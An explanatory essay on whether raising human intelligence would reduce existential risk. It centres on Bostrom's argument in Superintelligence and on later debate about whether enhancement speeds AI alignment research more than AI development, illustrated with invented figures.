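# Would a more intelligent humanity manage existential risk better?

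## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises people's ability to think, learn and solve problems. Coffee and schooling count, but the debate about humanity's survival concerns a large and lasting biological increase in many people's ability, enough to make an average person gifted. Since the late 2000s, philosophers, futurists and AI researchers have disagreed about whether such an increase would make humanity safer. Those in favour think the worst dangers of this century are hard problems that more intelligent people would be better at solving, while those against point out that human intelligence produced several of these dangers.

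Much of the disagreement is about which abilities would grow. Higher intelligence would almost certainly make people better at solving technical problems, since that is close to what the word means, but it is much less clear whether it would improve foresight, coordination, or judgement about which risks to run. If only technical ability grew, a more intelligent humanity would produce both vaccines and new pathogens faster, and existential risk could rise or fall overall.

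### One reactor, four abilities

A society that wants nuclear power may have engineers who can build a reactor, which is technically demanding. Benson-Tilsen (2025) remarks in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that it is much easier to pile up nuclear material that melts down than to draw steady, usable heat from it. Foreseeing a meltdown is a different achievement, which takes people who ask what happens when the pumps fail and act on the answer before an accident has happened anywhere. The society must then agree on safety rules and keep to them, although every operator would save money by breaking them and suspects that the others already do. And somebody has to care about the people downwind, who may be foreign or not yet born and have no vote on where the plant goes.

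Each of these four abilities can exist without the rest. Brilliant builders can fail to imagine an accident. An engineer may predict it exactly but work for a firm whose competitors refuse any costly rule. Strict, well-enforced rules may protect only the towns whose representatives wrote them. A kind and far-sighted public may lack the physics to build anything. Evidence that intelligence helps with one ability is therefore only weak evidence that it helps with the others, and anyone who favours enhancement has to make the case separately for technical problem-solving, foresight, cooperation and values. Institutions affect all four, because pay, prestige and law influence which problems clever people work on.

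### The risks in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This loss of potential distinguishes it from ordinary catastrophe. Humanity would recover from an earthquake that killed a million people, whereas extinction would also remove everything that later generations might have done. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) use a related term, "Ultimate Harm", for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Some people who accept the definition of existential risk don't think that such risks should take priority over all other causes. Riley Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad sets out one argument against giving them that priority.

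The literature covers pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, but most of the recent argument is about the risk from superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave several reasons to think that machines could reach that level, including that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that people could copy an artificial mind so that each copy starts with all that its predecessor knew. He left open whether the result would be good or bad, and suggested that the answer might depend on the goals that designers give the system at the outset.

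Bostrom later called the problem of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend the control problem. Most people who work on it now call their field alignment research. They distinguish it from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able without making them safer. The machine-intelligence transition is the change from a world run by human minds to one that contains superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argues in *The Problem* that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. On that view, humanity may have to solve the control problem on the first attempt, which is why this group cares so much about the supply of very able problem-solvers.

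### Intelligence, and what an IQ test leaves out

In this report, intelligence means the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking rather than by money, strength or time. This is close to the definition in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026), which in principle includes creativity, good judgement and even political charisma, but excludes kindness, determination and conscientiousness. Psychologists have long used a similarly broad definition. The American Psychological Association's 1995 statement, reproduced in *Intelligence as a Developing Function*, includes understanding complex ideas, learning from experience, adapting to one's surroundings and overcoming obstacles by thought. The association adds that a person's performance varies by occasion and domain.

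Psychologists measure something narrower. According to *Critical Thinking*, a typical IQ test covers vocabulary, working memory, spatial puzzles, analogies and timed tasks, and scores correlate with school results, job skills and a lower likelihood of crime. University entrance exams such as the American SAT correlate with IQ tests about as well as IQ tests correlate with each other, as *The Intelligent Attitude* notes, so studies often use them as a stand-in. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the results so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Human intelligence amplification (HIA), advocates' term since the early 2020s for strong cognitive enhancement, means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points. A 30-point gain would lift an average person above roughly 98% of their peers, and a 50-point gain would lift them above all but about one in 2,300.

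The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018) that IQ tests do not assess judgement and decision-making, partly because of how the questions are written. An IQ question states its problem plainly, and test-takers try as hard as they can to solve it. A test of rational thinking often suggests an answer that feels right but is wrong, and test-takers have to notice this without prompting, reject the answer and find a better one. Scores on the two kinds of test correlate, but loosely enough that many people do well on one and badly on the other.

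Stanovich illustrates the gap with a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes with room for one more item in working memory. Baron and Stanovich both expect that very little would change. People would buy the same useless remedies and misjudge the same risks, only more quickly. No experiment supports this intuition. The pill also acts overnight on adults whose habits are already set, while a child who grew up with 40 extra points might learn quite different habits. Still, the argument for enhancement has to address Baron's point that extra capacity does not by itself replace a bad method with a good one.

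Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for the whole range of cognitive capacities, including social intuition and wisdom, and *Adaptive Intelligence* also argues that intelligence, creativity and wisdom have more in common than the separate research traditions suggest. In this broad sense, a more intelligent humanity would choose better almost by definition, but it is unclear whether anyone knows how to produce one. In the narrow sense, intelligence means IQ. As Benson-Tilsen concedes, IQ is the trait that scientists can measure and so perhaps raise, but the claim that raising it would improve foresight and judgement needs separate evidence. An argument that takes the benefits from the broad sense and the feasibility from the narrow one leaves out that evidence.

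### Wisdom and civilizational competence

Wisdom is good judgement about what to aim at and what to leave alone. It includes awareness of one's own errors and regard for others and for the long term. Igor Grossmann and colleagues surveyed psychologists and moral scientists and found that most definitions share two features, moral aspirations and a kind of thinking about one's own thinking. *Wisdom in the digital age* describes the second as knowing the limits of one's knowledge and weighing other people's viewpoints against one's own. Writers in the tradition of Aristotle ask for more. *Intelligence and Moral Development* includes in practical wisdom the ability to notice what is ethically at stake in a situation and then carry out the best course of action, which a person who knows the rules may still fail to do.

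*How to measure wisdom* compares four measures of wisdom with tests of two aspects of intelligence, inductive reasoning and vocabulary. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even the highest leaves about 95 percent of the variation in wisdom scores unexplained. Three of the measures rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and these could easily miss a real link because a foolish person may well report being wise. But the fourth, which grades how people reason aloud about difficult life problems, also correlated only weakly with the two tests, at 0.10 and 0.13.

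Benson-Tilsen illustrates the resulting worry with a three-year-old who is given an adult's strength. The child would endanger the household unless also given an adult's self-control. The comparison assumes that humanity's strength would grow while its self-control stayed the same, and this assumption is what the two sides dispute.

Wisdom and intelligence are traits of individual people, while civilizational competence is how well humanity as a whole foresees large dangers, agrees on a response and carries it out. Competence depends on individual minds and on how people work together. Bostrom lists scientific journals, anonymous peer review and the norm against personal attacks in scientific discussion among the things that raise collective intelligence, and these work without changing anyone's brain. Competence can presumably also fall this way, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

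Competence of any kind also leaves some disagreements unsettled. Stanovich points out that no policy both minimises global warming and maximises economic output. People who understand the facts equally well still balance the two differently because they value different things. This is less of a problem for existential risk than for most public questions, since hardly anyone wants humanity to end. But people can still disagree about how much prosperity to give up now for a small reduction in the risk.

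### The means of enhancement

The mildest ways to raise intelligence are familiar, such as better nutrition in infancy and drugs that sharpen memory or concentration. The stronger proposals are mostly genetic. In embryo selection, parents using IVF choose among their embryos with the help of genetic scores. Gene editing would change the DNA in an adult's brain cells or in the cells from which a child will grow. Brain implants would add connections within one brain, between two people's brains, or between a brain and a computer. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen favours the genetic methods that begin before birth and dismisses most drugs and training programmes as too weak to matter. Whether any strong method could be ready in time is a separate question.

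### Who has argued the matter

The futurist Jamais Cascio brought the idea to a wide readership with *Get Smarter* (2009), an essay in *The Atlantic*. It opens about 74,000 years ago, when a volcano at what is now Lake Toba in Sumatra erupted with more than a thousand times the force of Mount St. Helens. The climate was already close to an ice age, and some scientists think the human population fell to a few thousand families. The eruption came during two million years of violent climate swings, which Cascio, following the neurophysiologist William Calvin, credits with producing the modern mind. In Calvin's view, the skill of hitting a moving animal with a stone grew into a capacity for planning ahead. Cascio argues that humanity survived by getting smarter and can do so again in the face of pandemics, food shortages and new biological technology, this time without waiting for evolution.

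Cascio had little interest in engineered geniuses and thought that implants and altered genes would go out of date like any other gadget. Cascio expected the gains to come from drugs and from software that filters information and helps people plan. Cascio also suspected that a machine mind would be a narrowly useful tool, not an apocalyptic one. The Foresight Institute's *Smart Cascio article in Atlantic* singled out that passage as the point where some transhumanists disagreed.

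The prehistoric parallel is weaker than it looks. Natural selection was very slow and worked through the deaths of those who failed to cope. More importantly, several of the dangers on Cascio's list are products of human ingenuity, so greater intelligence could make them worse, which is not true of an ice age. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated this point in the same year, arguing over whether smarter people would prevent more disasters than they caused.

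Since 2008, Persson and Savulescu have argued that cognitive enhancement adds to the danger for as long as people's morals lag behind their technology. They call for research into moral enhancement, meaning interventions to improve people's motives, alongside cognitive enhancement, which they do not want to stop. Bostrom concludes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that enhancement would probably leave humanity better prepared for machine superintelligence. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, places that claim beside the rival claim that enhancement is dangerous because it is itself a path to superintelligence.

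Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, his colleague there, want governments to halt the development of superintelligence first, with human enhancement to follow. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein could solve the alignment problem given years or decades. They reject the idea that such people could win a race against AI companies already at work.

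Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has written the most complete list of the arguments, in one essay on the reasons for HIA (2025) and another on the reasons against it (2026). Benson-Tilsen is an advocate who works to bring HIA about and, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), helps to recommend which projects should share the $2–4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned to spend on human enhancement and empowerment that year. Benson-Tilsen still looks honestly for problems in the essay against HIA, but does not believe many of the reasons it lists. The essay in favour begins with deference to Yudkowsky, whose support for HIA is part of the reason Benson-Tilsen supports it. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, so agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than their number would suggest.

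## Bostrom's argument that a more intelligent humanity would be better prepared

The best-known argument that cognitive enhancement would reduce existential risk is Bostrom's, which takes up about three pages in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He asks which technologies humanity should want sooner and which later. He answers mostly from what he calls the impersonal standpoint, which gives people alive today no more weight than people who might live later. From that standpoint, a great deal depends on whether humanity has a long future, so he judges a technology chiefly by whether it raises or lowers existential risk.

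### Putting technologies in a safer order

His guiding principle, differential technological development, is that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against nature or other technologies. He first proposed it in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. In biology, the principle meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons. The 2002 paper already lists intelligence augmentation among the technologies that humanity should pursue as vigorously as possible. Bostrom briefly explains that it could make people smarter and make necessary regulation easier to enforce.

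Scientists often object that steering research is futile because somebody else will do whatever one country refuses to fund. Bostrom observes that they hardly ever say this when a government offers them more money. He is willing to grant most of the premise, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. Even then, it matters who develops a technology, in what circumstances, and when it arrives, since a vaccine, for example, is much more useful a year before an outbreak than a year after.

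The principle is hard to apply. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with machines, and others call them obviously dangerous, because a company or government might use them to control people. Bostrom has also changed his mind about superintelligence. In 2002 he wanted it early, as a defence against nanotechnology, but by 2014 he thought a later arrival might well be safer.

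Cognitive enhancement is hard to classify as helpful or harmful for a similar reason. Smarter people would be more likely to solve the control problem, but they would also build machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to work on it. Bostrom had strong reasons to want that time, because when he wrote, researchers had only recently recognised the control problem and most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old. Anything that brings superintelligence closer therefore needs a defence, and Bostrom attempts to defend enhancement in three pages.

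### The argument in outline

Bostrom writes in continuous prose. Set out as numbered premises, his reasoning runs as follows.

1. Raising human intelligence would speed up technological and political change in general, including both the development of machine intelligence and work on the control problem.
2. Existential risks are either state risks, which build up for as long as humanity stays in a certain condition, or step risks, which come with making a particular transition.
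3. State risk is low at present, so it makes little difference to that risk whether humanity reaches the dangerous transitions a few years earlier or later.
4. The pace of change therefore matters mainly through how well prepared humanity is when it makes those transitions.
5. Preparedness for superintelligence depends mainly on how much progress researchers have made on the control problem by then, and on how skilled the people are who must apply it.
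6. Enhancement would raise that skill.
7. Enhancement would not reduce the progress on the control problem, and would probably increase it.
8. Enhancement is therefore probably desirable, at least where the risk from superintelligence is concerned.

### What it would mean to speed everything up

Bostrom starts with an imaginary "universal accelerator", which speeds up everything. If the world ran at double speed, AI developers would reach superintelligence in half the time, but safety researchers would also finish their work in half the time, people would age twice as fast, and asteroids would arrive twice as often. Events would still happen in the same order. Speeding things up is therefore not dangerous or safe in itself, and the effect of enhancement depends on what would stay at its old pace.

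He then imagines a more useful device, a "macro-structural development accelerator", which is a lever that speeds up changes in the large features of the human condition, such as technology, political order and culture, without changing the pace of daily life. Children still take about twenty years to grow up, and a career still lasts about forty. Fifty thousand years ago, the lever was in effect near its slowest setting. A thousand years could pass without a significant invention, although Bostrom suspects that the average person's day was more eventful than it is now.

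Bostrom treats cognitive enhancement as roughly a lever that takes humanity through each stage of its history in fewer years. People then spend less time exposed to the dangers of each stage, but they also get less experience of each new technology before the next one arrives. Bostrom had already given a reason in 2009 to expect faster technological progress. All inventions and theories pass through human minds, so he thought brain power was arguably the main limit on progress. He gives no reason to expect political development to speed up too, and asks readers to suppose that it would. If enhancement sped up research but not parliaments and treaties, humanity would meet each new technology with less mature institutions than it would otherwise have had.

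### State risk, step risk and the price of a delay

A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, as when a soldier keeps his head above the parapet and a sniper has longer to hit him. Asteroids and supervolcanoes pose state risks to humanity, and so does nuclear war for as long as rival countries have no authority above them. A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is complete, as when the soldier crosses a minefield, and running twice as fast does not halve it. Bostrom thinks that creating superintelligence could be a step risk if machines went from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. The danger would then depend on what people had prepared beforehand, and hardly at all on whether the transition took milliseconds or hours.

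State risk is a reason to hurry if a safer condition lies ahead. With step risk, whether to postpone the transition depends on the particular risk, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the EA Forum's online encyclopedia. Postponing helps only if people can use the time to make the transition safer.

Bostrom gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how the two risks trade off. Suppose that humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year and would face a step risk of 20% if it built superintelligence now. Building it now gives an 80% chance of survival. If humanity waits ten years instead, it has a 99% chance of surviving the wait. If researchers also use that decade to cut the step risk to 15%, the overall chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.85, or about 84%. The state risk during the wait lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, while the research raises it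 by about five. Waiting would still be slightly safer than building now if the researchers cut the step risk only to 19%.

The answer changes if the state risk is high enough. The table varies only the state risk, with the same ten-year wait and the same fall in step risk from 20% to 15%. Waiting improves the chance of survival only if it raises it above 80%, the chance without any delay.

| State risk per year | Chance of surviving the ten-year wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the step |
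|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| 0.6% | 94.2% | 80.0% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 76.9% |

Binder worked out the general rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the state risk. In the invented example, the chance of a safe step rises from 80% to 85% in ten years, a proportional increase of about 0.6% a year, so the delay breaks even at a state risk of 0.6% a year.

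In 2014 Bostrom judged that state risk was low, writing that an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stood still. In 2026 he expected the background danger to grow as other powerful technologies appeared. But the premise has some room for error, since in the example the yearly risk would have to be six times higher before waiting stopped being worthwhile.

If state risk is this low, the pace of history matters mostly through its effect on preparedness. Bostrom uses "preparedness" to mean how favourable conditions actually are at the critical moment and how well placed the main decision-makers are to act, not how much effort people have put into preparing. Enhancement could give humanity abler people but fewer years to prepare than it would have with people much like those of today.

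### Progress on the control problem, and the skill to apply it

The better side of the trade depends on the problem. Bostrom thinks that the control problem mostly requires foresight, reasoning and theoretical insight. Nobody can gain direct experience of an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rapidly improves to far beyond the human level, until it is too late to use that experience, and there are few close historical parallels. He concludes that what may matter is how much intellectual progress researchers have made on the control problem by the time of the explosion, and how much skill and intelligence people have at that moment to apply the best solutions and improvise whatever is missing. The number of years before the explosion may not matter much in itself.

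Bostrom thinks enhancement would obviously help with (b). This is hard to dispute, as long as the enhanced people are the ones doing the work.

The effect on (a) is less obvious, because enhancement brings the arrival of superintelligence closer. It depends on how much enhancement speeds up safety research relative to AI development. Suppose that without enhancement superintelligence arrives in 30 years and safety researchers complete one unit of work a year, or 30 units in total. If enhancement doubles the pace of both AI development and safety research, superintelligence arrives in 15 years and the researchers still complete 30 units. If it triples the pace of safety research but only doubles that of AI development, they complete 45 units. If it doubles the pace of safety research but triples that of AI development, superintelligence arrives in ten years and they complete only 20 units.

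Bostrom views enhancement favorably but judges faster computer chips undesirable on balance, partly because they bring machine intelligence closer without anyone having thought harder about how to control it. They also make it easier to build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works.

So far enhancement looks neutral for (a). Bostrom has two reasons for thinking it would do better. The first is that solving the control problem depends on extreme intellectual ability even more than building machine intelligence does. AI developers can learn a lot from experiments, so a team of moderate ability with plenty of time can make a lot of progress by trying things and keeping what works. Bostrom saw little room for this in work on the control problem. If time is a poor substitute for talent there, extra talent should help safety research more than it helps AI development. This is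 a claim about how two research fields work, and one of them, AI safety, was tiny when he made it. Whether intelligence favours safety over capabilities is the most disputed point in his argument.

His other reason is that more capable people and societies are more likely to see that the control problem needs work. The danger is in the future and has no precedent, so people have to recognize it by reasoning. He offers anecdotal support in an endnote, where he says that the people who took the problem seriously in 2014 seemed to come disproportionately from one extreme end of the intelligence distribution. He allows that there could be other explanations, and there is an obvious one. The idea had circulated mainly among philosophers, mathematicians and programmers who enjoy abstract argument, so the few people who had heard of it were already unusual. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence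 about what a more intelligent public would notice, and research on how well intelligent people foresee risks is a better guide.

### When experience has to do the teaching

Bostrom also describes a case in which enhancement would do harm. Suppose that somebody will one day invent a weapon so destructive that every later war carries a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be for states to stop fighting wars before the weapon exists. Such a change is possible, since the countries of the European Union fought each other for centuries and are now at peace. Bostrom imagines that civilising influences might bring it about gradually. Alternatively, shocks such as small nuclear wars might frighten governments into creating the necessary global institutions, and in both cases humanity would learn mainly from experience.

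An example with invented figures shows how enhancement could do harm here. In this example, states will need sixty years to give up war and will fight one major war a decade until then. Without enhancement, the weapon arrives in fifty years, so humanity has to get through one war with the weapon in existence, and has a 90% chance of doing so. If enhancement brings the weapon in thirty years but does not help states to learn any faster, humanity has to get through three such wars, and its chance falls to 73%. In a case like this, Bostrom writes, enhancement would be undesirable, "serving merely to burn the fuse faster".

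Bostrom extends his conclusion beyond superintelligence only to other dangers that call for foresight and reliable abstract reasoning. He leaves out dangers that call for gradual adaptation to experience, or for generations of cultural maturing and institution-building, and these could make up a large share of existential risk. Preventing nuclear war seems to depend heavily on such slow learning. Managing engineered pandemics probably requires both abstract reasoning and slow learning, since a brilliant biologist may design a vaccine in weeks while governments take several outbreaks to learn to report cases honestly.

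Superintelligence may need both as well. A reliable method of control protects nobody unless the companies and governments that build AI use it, and some of them might have to accept a delay that their rivals refuse. A few pages earlier, Bostrom includes slow social trends among his reasons for preferring that superintelligence arrive later. People might learn to get along better, countries might integrate politically, and by the end of the century humanity would have another hundred years of mistakes to learn from. If enhancement brought superintelligence forward by twenty years, all the research on control might still get done, but humanity could lose twenty years of these trends. Bostrom does not count that loss when he weighs enhancement.

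In another endnote, he considers the idea that humanity might do well to face an easier danger first, such as nanotechnology, because this would force it to build better institutions and so help it prepare for superintelligence. He does not adopt the idea, but it makes sense only if institutions matter for superintelligence too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives examples of what institutions might have to settle, including the rights of digital beings and the division of newly valuable resources in space. Forethought expects these questions to arrive much faster than human institutions can normally handle, with no time for slow trial and error. Laws and norms that need time to develop would suffer whether the rapid change came from AI, as Forethought expects, or from enhanced humans.

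Much therefore depends on whether greater intelligence speeds up political learning. More intelligent diplomats could perhaps learn from one narrow escape what their predecessors learned from three. Bostrom leaves the question open, saying only that enhancement would be undesirable if it did not speed up such learning by much.

### A tentative conclusion, and an assumption about coordination

Bostrom's claim is weaker than some readers have taken it to be. He writes that "we might tentatively conclude" that enhancement is desirable, and he limits this conclusion to the risks of an intelligence explosion. He adds that a push for cognitive enhancement could have side effects, such as faster progress in selecting or engineering genes for traits other than intelligence. In the preface, he warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

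Bostrom's argument gives the least support to the idea that enhancement would improve coordination. In an endnote to his two factors, he adds that the degree of international trust before the intelligence explosion may also matter, but he does not argue that enhancement would increase it. He discusses technology races and collaboration separately later in the chapter, and the weakness of global governance became a theme of his later work.

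Yet Bostrom's argument for enhancement also assumes coordination, with little defence. He supposes that enhancement would accelerate macro-structural development, which means supposing that political order would advance along with technology. He also says that more capable societies would see the need for work on the control problem, but this moves quickly from individuals who understand a danger to a society that spends money on it. As with the reactor operators and their safety rules, people can all understand a danger and still fail to act on it.

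This gap does not defeat the argument, because even if enhancement left coordination unchanged, humanity would still gain from better research and more skilful people at the critical moment. Enhancement would make things worse overall only if faster change damaged coordination enough to outweigh these gains. Bostrom does not estimate the damage or the gains, and it is hard to see how anyone could have in 2014.

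### What Bostrom has said since

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave in Oxford in July 2014, Bostrom went through a list of developments and asked whether humanity should want more or less of each. His best guess was that faster progress in biological cognitive enhancement would be good. He put "Yes" beside it on his slide, but only a question mark beside economic growth. Growth also speeds up many things at once, so he presumably thought that enhancement would do more than speed up development in general.

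In the same talk, Bostrom treated technology, insight and coordination as separate needs of humanity, and suggested that it might want more insight and coordination before it acquires certain technologies. Enhancement would probably add to both insight and technology, and may or may not add to coordination. Near the end, he recommended building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, focusing less on gaining powers and more on the propensity to use them well. Intelligence is itself a power, so this advice supports enhancement only if smarter people also use their powers better. He also warned that conclusions about technology policy tend to reverse each time someone notices a new consideration, and he saw no reason to think he had found the last one.

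He held much the same view the following year. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), a funder's notes on a discussion with him, he thought human enhancement was likely to reduce existential risk and that faster progress in cognitive genomics, the study of the genes behind mental ability, might reduce it too. He also said that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would be a substantial net gain, because the safety field was so much smaller. This reasoning does not carry over to enhancement, because a general rise in intelligence would improve the people already in both fields rather than add an equal number of people to each.

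Robert Gebelhoff of *The Washington Post* asked Bostrom how to balance the risks of human enhancement against those of AI. Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter* reprints Bostrom's answer. He said that people should not judge enhancement solely by its effect on AI. He thought humanity might eventually reach a high level of technology without enhancement, but could get there sooner with it. Enhancement might also make progress less like a billion monkeys at a billion typewriters and more like "the work of insight and purpose", which might improve the odds of foreseeing and avoiding some hazards. And if people are going to build superintelligence, he said, one may wish them to be as competent as possible.

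The point about character goes a little beyond the book. Somebody who understands why a design works has some chance of predicting where it will fail, but trial and error shows only that it has worked so far. A more intelligent humanity might therefore make safer discoveries as well as faster ones. But Bostrom said only that this "might" happen. The blog Afflictor introduces his answer by suggesting that enhancement may be the only way to avoid extinction, a much stronger claim than any he makes in it.

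In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to the question of delay, this time counting only the interests of people who already exist. Delay does much more harm on this view, because people go on dying of illness and old age in the meantime. His model gives the average living person 40 more years, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, so about 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay also cut the step risk from 20% to 15%, as in the earlier example, it would help humanity as a whole, but the chance that someone now alive would live through a safe transition would still fall from 80% to about 66%.

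*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not replace Bostrom's 2014 argument, which takes the impersonal standpoint. In an introductory note to the online version, he says that he had planned an impersonal analysis too but left it for future work that "might never get done". He says little about enhancement in the paper. In a footnote he mentions Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that genetically enhanced geniuses should help humanity through the transition, but he does not assess it.

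One part of the paper does bear on Bostrom's case for enhancement. In 2014 he thought that trial and error could play only a limited role in solving the control problem. In 2026 he expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year before it slows down. He does not present this as a correction of the book, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2014 view. If much of the progress comes from testing working systems, researchers of ordinary ability can contribute more of it than he once thought, and extra intelligence gives safety research less of a special advantage. Skill at the critical moment would matter more, because researchers would have to get a lot right within a few months.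 But they would have very capable AI to help them, and the better that help is, the less a gain in human intelligence may add.

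## Whether intelligence speeds up safety work more than dangerous work

Bostrom expects extra talent to help more with the control problem than with AI development, because developers can replace much of their talent with trial and error and alignment researchers mostly cannot. If the reverse is true, enhancement would make superintelligence more dangerous. Even if he is right, the advantage may be too small to change the outcome.

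### A race with invented numbers

Suppose developers need 30 more years to build superintelligence, and alignment researchers need 40 to learn how to control it. Without enhancement, superintelligence arrives ten years too early. If enhancement makes both groups work 1.5 times as fast, the developers finish in 20 years and the alignment researchers in 26.7, so superintelligence still arrives 6.7 years too early. If it makes developers only 1.2 times as fast and alignment researchers 1.7 times as fast, the alignment researchers finish in 23.5 years, 1.5 years before superintelligence arrives.

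A treaty could hold superintelligence back until somebody can control it. If governments need 25 years to agree on one, however clever their diplomats are, it arrives with five years to spare in the 30-year world but five years late in the 20-year world. Enhancement that helped both kinds of research equally would therefore doom a world that would otherwise have survived.

| Speed-up of AI development | Speed-up of alignment research | Superintelligence arrives | Control is ready | Treaty (year 25) |
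|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Year 30 | Year 40 | 5 years early |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Year 20 | Year 26.7 | 5 years late |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | Year 25 | Year 28.6 | Just in time |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | Year 25 | Year 23.5 | Just in time |

Control comes first only if the speed-up of alignment research, divided by the speed-up of AI development, is greater than 40/30, or about 1.33. Speed-ups of 1.7 and 1.2 meet this condition, with a ratio of 1.42. A treaty adds a separate condition. It takes the same time however fast research goes, so it arrives in time only if enhancement speeds up AI development by a factor of no more than 30/25, or 1.2.

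A ratio between 1 and 1.33 still helps if a partial solution is worth something. In the third row of the table, alignment researchers have done 87.5% of their work when superintelligence arrives, compared with 75% in the first two rows.

The later enhancement begins, the more it also has to speed up alignment research relative to AI development for control to arrive before superintelligence. If enhancement begins in year 15, developers have 15 years of work left and alignment researchers have 25, so the ratio of the two speed-ups has to exceed 1.67. Speed-ups of 1.2 for developers and 1.7 for alignment researchers would then bring superintelligence in year 27.5 and control in year 29.7.

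In the example, alignment starts out behind, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a reason to expect this. Anyone who hopes to protect the world with a controlled superintelligence has to make most of the same advances as a careless developer and also solve the control problem.

Figures like 1.7 and 1.2 might arise because enhancement speeds up only the thinking in a job. If thinking takes up a share p of the time, and enhanced people think m times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / (1 − p + p/m) times as fast. With m = 3, AI development goes 1.2 times as fast if thinking takes a quarter of its time and the rest goes on building data centres, raising money and waiting for training runs. Alignment research goes 1.7 times as fast if thinking takes about 62% of its time. If the shares were equal, both fields would speed up equally. Bostrom's premise therefore amounts to a claim that thinking takes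 up a much larger share of alignment research than of AI development.

### An earlier dispute about economic growth

A year before *Superintelligence* came out, writers on LessWrong argued over a similar question about economic growth. Yudkowsky (2013) started the debate with *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* "FAI" is short for Friendly AI, his name at the time for a superintelligence with good goals. He had grown up believing that growth was close to the best thing that could happen to humanity, and he was uncomfortable to find himself hoping for stagnation.

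Yudkowsky based his argument on the difference between serial and parallel work. If a theory needs twenty insights, each building on the one before, and each takes a year, the theory takes twenty years however many people a funder hires. He thought Friendly AI was largely this kind of work, while developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces made at the same time and make more use of raw computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers and more computers, so it would help the dangerous project more and leave less time for the safe one, which is why he wished the deadline were 2055 instead of 2035.

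Yudkowsky also considered the reply that a richer world would develop intelligence amplification sooner. He answered that the same general progress would speed up AI, so there might be less safety research before amplification arrived and less time to use it afterwards. He didn't recommend sabotaging the economy, since he thought any one person's effect on growth was tiny.

Katja Grace, another LessWrong writer, replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013) that he had the direction of the effect backwards. She argued that economic growth without much population growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what would have taken several, and no newcomer has to learn the subject from the beginning. For a researcher, growth is like slowing down time, because a driverless car or a better coffee lid leaves more of the day for thinking.

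Grace's reply fits enhancement better than it fits growth. A coffee lid saves a researcher a few seconds, but a more intelligent researcher might reach each of the twenty insights in half the time. But Grace assumed that the number of AI researchers need not change much as the economy grew, and enhancement would change it. Many people who now lack the ability to do AI research would gain it. Parallel work can use these extra researchers, so enhancement helps it as well as serial work.

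Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, applied Yudkowsky's argument to enhancement later that year. He expected strong enhancement to spread widely and speed up growth and science. He leaned, with regret, towards thinking that slower progress gave the world a better chance, so enhancement was probably bad. He also doubted that alignment needed superhuman talent. He guessed that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them. If they failed, he thought it would likely be because of poor philosophical skill, which might not improve much with IQ above about 140. He offered this as a quick sketch, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

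Yudkowsky's current support for enhancement conflicts less with his 2013 worry than it first appears to, because he wants AI development halted first. During that halt, any speed-up of alignment research would be a gain.

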